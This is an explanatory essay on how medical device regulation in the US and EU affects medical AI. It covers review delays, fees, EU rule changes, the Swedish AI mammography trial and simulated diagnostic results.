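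The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Stents differed in ways that mattered to patients and that doctors couldn't see without a trial. In one comparison, patients with Medtronic's Endeavor stent had 20% fewer deaths, heart attacks and other major heart problems within nine months than patients with a Johnson & Johnson stent. But ventilator tubing has been around for a long time, and a trial of a new brand would probably teach doctors little. Rogers also mostly counted serious injuries, and that count can miss a device that works less well than its rivals but doesn't obviously fail.

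### Europe tightens its rules, then reconsiders

The European Union (EU) moved in the direction that Grennan and Town's results support. A 2017 law, which took effect in 2021, tightened its rules for medical devices. The notified bodies could not keep up with the work, and the EU extended the transition several times, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. In 2023 the EU gave makers of higher-risk devices until the end of 2027 to get a new certificate, and makers of other devices until the end of 2028. It did so because devices might otherwise become unavailable to patients, according to the announcement reprinted in Quality Digest.

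According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service, an official evaluation found that the new rules caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. But we can't judge how well the rules screen out unsafe devices from the loss of supply, because the devices that disappeared may have been unsafe or merely unprofitable.

The effect on safety is hard to measure. Grennan and Town noted that the EU had no public database of device introductions or recalls in the years they studied, so researchers have a poor record of how safe devices were before the change. The extensions add to the difficulty because many older devices have stayed on sale under their old certificates, while new products have had to meet the new rules. Europe may therefore have experienced much of the delay caused by the new rules before getting their full benefit.

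In December 2025, the European Commission proposed looser device rules in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The most important change for AI is to the rule that sorts software into risk classes. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025), some software would drop into a class that needs no assessment by a notified body. The current rule puts most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions, in higher classes.

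The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the EU's AI Act, a general law with extra requirements for high-risk AI systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the aim as a leaner and cheaper set of rules. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a critique of looser rules by the campaign group Health Action International, argued that legal uncertainty could itself slow the adoption of AI, because hospitals and patients need to trust it first. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to keep medical devices fully under the AI Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

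The rest of the reform is still being negotiated. By early December 2026, the Parliament's health committee had approved a version that largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

### Is medical AI more like a stent or ventilator tubing?

The answer depends on what the software does, and especially on whether its users can see its mistakes.

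| Type of AI | Can users see a mistake? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or measures parts of the body for a doctor to check | Usually, and they can correct it | Tubing, once its common faults are known |
| Moves urgent scans up the list | They see false alarms, but a missed case looks like any other scan | In between |
| Scores a suspicious spot | Often only after a biopsy or a later diagnosis | Stents |
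| Screens eyes without a doctor | Rarely, since clinic staff can't read the images | Stents |
| Drafts radiology reports with generative AI | Only if the radiologist checks every statement | Stents, partly because it is so new |

When the FDA exempted devices from 510(k) review in 1998, one condition was that users could easily detect changes to the device, or that changes were unlikely to increase the risk. The FDA cited a similar condition when it refused Harrison.ai's petition to exempt radiology AI. So some of Rogers's most reassuring evidence comes from devices that met the kind of condition the FDA says radiology AI does not meet.

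Rogers also left out changes from Class III to II that companies had asked for. Patents for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large as for changes the FDA started itself. Companies may ask for looser rules when they already have products waiting, as Harrison.ai did. If the FDA had granted its petition and a surge of new products had followed, the looser rules might not have caused all of it.

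Age is a poor guide to how well people understand software. The FDA approved the first computer-aided mammography system in 1998, so this kind of product is close to Rogers's 30-year threshold. But a new model or an update can introduce errors that no earlier version made, whereas ventilator tubing doesn't change after a hospital buys it. A standard could partly address this by requiring fixed tests of every new version, much as a PCCP does.

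Many AI companies are small, which is another reason for caution about loosening the rules. In Rogers's study, looser rules attracted inexperienced companies most, while the safety gains came mainly from large ones. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance so that insurers would check their products, but there is little sign that insurers check medical AI this way. Ending review would also put little extra legal pressure on companies, because patients can already sue over most AI devices. The 2015 change, the closest precedent, had no measurable effect on device safety.

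Some AI products may not need a trial as long as a stent's. Most of the extra time in American stent trials went on recruiting patients. A company that tests its software on stored scans doesn't have to recruit anyone, so regulators could ask for large tests on many kinds of scanner without adding years. Software that acts without a doctor may still need a trial.

Europe's proposal to lower the risk class of some software looks reasonable for an app that records a patient's blood pressure, but much less reasonable for one that decides whether a patient needs a specialist. If the proposal becomes law, researchers could use Rogers's method to compare software that moves to a lower class with similar software that doesn't. They would need to know how many patients used each product and what went wrong before and after the change, so hospitals and companies would have to start recording this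 before the new rules take effect.

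## Who is delayed most, and what does the delay cost?

Real reviews delay some products more than others, unlike the check in the invented example of 100 systems, which holds up every system for six months. A product that resembles an earlier one usually gets through faster than the first of its kind, and a wait that barely affects a large manufacturer can use up a startup's money. If new kinds of products and small companies wait longest, review changes which systems reach patients without necessarily favoring the safe ones.

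### The first device of its kind

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first high-risk device in each new product category with later ones. A working version of the study covered 847 premarket approvals in 249 categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

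Stern found that the newness of the technology explained little of the extra time. The FDA has approved implantable defibrillators since the 1980s, and from 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, the modified versions still took longer to approve.

Published guidance made much more difference. After the FDA explained what applications for nine device types should contain, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Some of that fall might have happened anyway as reviewers gained experience. But much of a pioneer's delay seems to arise because neither the company nor the FDA knows what evidence will be enough, and this delay does little to expose unsafe devices.

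The gap could be wider for AI. All the devices Stern studied went through premarket approval, where even a follower has to supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. A follower on the 510(k) route can cite a predicate and follow special controls that already list the tests. The pioneer has to work out those tests with the FDA and pay for a De Novo request, and its rivals can then use its device as their predicate. Of the two AI devices that received De Novo authorization in the spring of 2026, one took roughly twice as long as the median Traditional 510(k) and the other roughly three times as long. Two devices are too few for a reliable average, but a company still has a reason to build another triage product for head scans rather than the first product for a neglected disease.

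This may be part of why radiology dominates the FDA's list. Lee and Youn found that radiology's share of AI authorizations rose from 36% in the years up to 2015 to 85% in 2020–2022, as we would expect if each clearance made the next one easier. But the share fell to 78% in 2023–2025, when radiology had more predicates than ever. Neurology authorizations rose from six to 45 between those two periods.

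Radiology had other advantages. Scans have had a common digital format since the 1980s and 1990s, long before most other medical data were as easy to use, and finding something in an image is a clearly defined task. Scanner manufacturers could also add AI to machines they already sold. Among large established manufacturers, 93% of AI authorizations were in radiology, compared with 72% among startups. Lee and Youn did not test these explanations against each other. Based on their figures, I think radiology's lead came mostly from data and existing products, and predicates then reinforced it.

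### What does it cost a small company?

The FDA charges companies for reviewing their applications. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* gives the fees for October 2026 to September 2027.

| | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Yearly registration | $13,785 | $13,785, unless the FDA waives it for hardship |

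According to Lachman Consultants (2025), a company and its affiliates needed gross receipts below $100 million to get the discount the previous year. Under the next fee agreement, the FDA plans to lower fees for domestic companies, collect more from foreign companies, and let qualifying US small businesses skip the registration fee without proving hardship.

These fees are far smaller than what companies say they spend. Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed 204 device companies, with a median of 33 employees, for *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010). Companies reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) product from concept to clearance, including $24 million on activities linked to the FDA. For premarket approval, they reported an average of $94 million, including $75 million on FDA-linked activities.

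The survey is weak evidence of what regulation costs. Industry groups supported it, and Makower ran a device company and worked for a venture capital firm. About 31% of the companies approached through a trade association took part, as did about 17% of those approached through investors. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond, though they also say that other companies declined because they feared retribution. An accounting firm checked the calculations but not the method.

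The $24 million also includes testing that a careful company would have done even without the FDA. Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) found only one other published study that estimated costs for parts of the premarket approval process. Software tested on stored scans needs no animal studies or factory, so a typical AI product should cost much less to get cleared.

For a small AI company, the main expense is probably paying staff while it waits. A company with 33 employees who each cost $200,000 a year would spend $550,000 a month. If it took the De Novo route and waited 328 days, like the quicker of those two devices, instead of the 510(k) median of 170.5, the extra five months would cost about $2.8 million in salaries and overheads. The small-business fees for the two routes differ by about $41,000. The $2.8 million is an upper estimate, because the staff may do useful work during those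 months, but halving the fee would still help much less than shortening the wait.

Small companies may also wait longer. In a survey by Northwestern University researchers, reported by Redica, 510(k) review took 330 days for companies with fewer than 100 employees and 177 days for larger ones. Small companies may have less experience or more unusual products, so this gap doesn't show that the FDA treats them worse. In Stern's data, financially constrained companies were 25 to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers.

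Even so, startups hold 65% of medical AI authorizations by Lee and Youn's count. The cost of going first may have steered some of them towards products with a predicate.

### Do Americans wait longer than Europeans?

This question is hard to answer from authorization dates, as Transpara, the software in the Swedish mammography trial, shows. Its Dutch maker, ScreenPoint Medical, applied to the FDA on June 27, 2018 and received clearance 147 days later, on November 21. By then Europe already allowed the software for both ordinary and three-dimensional mammograms (tomosynthesis), according to Applied Radiology's *ScreenPoint Medical receives FDA clearance for screening mammography AI software*.

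The FDA cleared a later version of Transpara for three-dimensional mammograms, as AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint gets FDA nod for Transpara 3D* reported. The matching record in 510k Database's *FDA 510(k) Premarket Notification* dates the decision March 5, 2020, so Americans waited at least 15 months longer than Europeans for this use. The FDA had the application for only 104 days of that time. ScreenPoint spent part of the rest on a reader study, perhaps mainly because the FDA wanted one.

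No large comparison of launch dates for AI products seems to exist. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% of 230 high-risk devices used in treatment reached another country before the United States. Where dates were available, the median gap was 5.1 years, while the median FDA review took just under a year.

Much of the remaining time probably went on trials. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* reports that, among 27 devices with priority status, the main trial took a median of three years and review took a median of 15 months. Companies may also have chosen to sell abroad first. AI software is rarely in this risk class and rarely needs such a trial, so its gap should be much shorter.

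Europe's advantage may also have disappeared for new products. In the 2010 survey, companies reported that a moderate-risk device took an average of seven months to get authorized in Europe and ten months from filing to clearance in the United States. Under Europe's stricter rules, certification now takes a median of about 19 to 22 months, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review from November 2026. That is more than three times the recent median for AI devices that went through a Traditional 510(k), although the two figures cover different devices.

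Harrison.ai nevertheless blames regulation for AI assisting with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. Carey reported that the company's petition included a chart comparing the findings that AI products can look for in the United States with those in Britain, the EU and Asia. The chart supports the claim that Americans have a narrower choice, but it doesn't show how much hospitals elsewhere use the wider one.

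The share of tasks that AI assists with depends on both authorization and adoption. Suppose authorized products cover 20% of radiology tasks and hospitals use them for 5% of those tasks, so AI assists with 1% of all radiology tasks. If the FDA authorized products for every task and hospitals adopted them at the same rate, the share would rise to 5%. If hospitals instead used the existing products for half of the tasks they cover, it would rise to 10%.

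The percentages are unknown, but adoption is clearly a large part of the problem. About a third of the trusts in the English chest imaging program were still not using their authorized, publicly funded software 18 months after its planned start. By contrast, the older mammography software spread across the United States once Medicare paid for it, even though it had to pass the FDA's strictest review. Harrison.ai's argument is strongest for broad products that hospitals can't buy at all. It is weakest as an explanation of why hospitals don't use products that are already available to them.

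### What would a month's wait cost in breast screening?

To estimate the harm from a delay, we need a system with a measured benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the Swedish trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest, with the software's help.

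The table converts the results to cancers per 100,000 women. (Figures for cancers found at screening are to the nearest ten.)

| | With AI | Two radiologists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 640 | 500 | +140 |
| – invasive | 510 | 410 | +100 |
| – in situ (not yet spreading into nearby tissue) | 130 | 90 | +40 |
| Found between screenings | 155 | 176 | −21 |

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The 12% fall in cancers between screenings could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from about 60 fewer cancers per 100,000 women to about 30 more.

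The AI group had 140 more cancers found at screening but only 21 fewer found between then and the next screening, so it had about 120 more in total. If the software had only found cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, the totals would have been about equal. Since the women were assigned at random, it is unlikely that more of those in the AI group had cancer to begin with. Without the software, most of the extra 120 would have been found at a later screening, or never.

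Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble, and treating such a cancer does only harm. The 80.5% figure doesn't show how many of these cancers were found, because it is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of all those found at or between screenings. If radiologists in the standard group had found 100 more harmless cancers, their figure would have risen from about 74% to 77% without helping anyone.

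In situ cancers are the main worry, since some never become dangerous. The AI group had about 50% more of them, but the measured sensitivity for them was similar in both groups (90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*), because screening finds nearly all the in situ cancers that doctors diagnose. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high grade, and most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took this pattern as a sign of real benefit. The pattern is encouraging, but small tumors that have not spread include slow-growing ones. Later screening rounds would help settle the question. If the software found cancers early, the standard group should catch up, and any excess that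 remained after many years would suggest overdiagnosis.

For a program that screens 100,000 women a year, a month without the software would therefore mean about 12 fewer cancers found at screening and perhaps two more found between screenings. The number of women harmed by the wait probably lies between those figures, and some of the 12 may be better off without a diagnosis. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, so we can't convert these figures into deaths. The saving in labor is more certain. The software cut readings by 44%, so a month's wait would mean more than 7,000 extra readings by radiologists.

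An American program might gain less, because most US mammograms already have only one reader. In a non-randomized study in Korea, where one radiologist also reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 501 to 570 per 100,000, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The increases were about 120 per 100,000 in Denmark and about 100 in Germany, based on figures in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. But in another Swedish study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by only 4%.

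### How much of that wait was regulation?

More than seven years passed between ScreenPoint's FDA application and the trial's main result.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review | June to November 2018 | 5 |
| From clearance to the first woman in the trial | November 2018 to April 2021 | 29 |
| Enrollment | April 2021 to December 2022 | 20 |
| Follow-up, analysis and publication | December 2022 to January 2026 | 38 |

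FDA review took about 5% of the total time. That excludes the time the company spent preparing its application, so regulation's true share is larger. But no regulator could have made the trial faster, because it took place in Sweden, where the software was already legal, and cancers between screenings take up to two years to appear.

Hospitals could have used the software throughout, and some did. But U.S. mammography centers got no extra payment for using it, and radiologists who remembered the previous generation of mammography software had good reason to wait for a trial.

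Multiplying 12 cancers a month by the whole seven years would overstate the expected harm of the delay, because nobody could have known from the early evidence what a large trial would find. The clearance in 2018 rested on a study in which radiologists read 240 mammograms with and without AI. *ESR Essentials* describes an early study of this kind in which AI raised the share of cancers that radiologists found from 83% to 86%. If one in three products with similar evidence turned out as good as this one and the other two made no difference, the expected harm of a month's wait in 2018 was four cancers, not 12.

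The product also changed. The trial used version 1.7, which came after the version the FDA cleared in 2018, and hospitals can now get version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but was no better at flagging those that appeared between screenings. If hospitals waited for a trial of each version, they would always be using an old one, so later versions need quicker tests.

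### A benefit shown only in simulation

Microsoft's MAI-DxO appears to offer a much larger gain. The system works through a patient's case by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that it was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

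If MAI-DxO replaced the physicians in 1,000 of the very hard cases, it would get 470 more diagnoses right. But hospitals would more likely give it to doctors as an adviser, and doctors don't always use good advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which an older model, GPT-4, scored 92% on written cases by itself. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be chance. If MAI-DxO helped doctors by the same two points, they would get 20 more diagnoses right per 1,000. Doctors may have learned to use such systems better since then, so the true gain could be anywhere between 20 and 470.

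Estimating the harm from a month's delay takes more than a correct count of extra diagnoses. We would also need to know how many such patients hospitals see each month, how often the right diagnosis leads to a treatment that works, and how much harm wrong answers and unnecessary tests cause. A simulation can't measure these benefits and harms because nobody is treated. A trial could randomly give some emergency departments the system and compare how soon patients get the right treatment in departments with and without it. For conditions that kill within days, it could produce an answer much sooner than the Swedish trial did.
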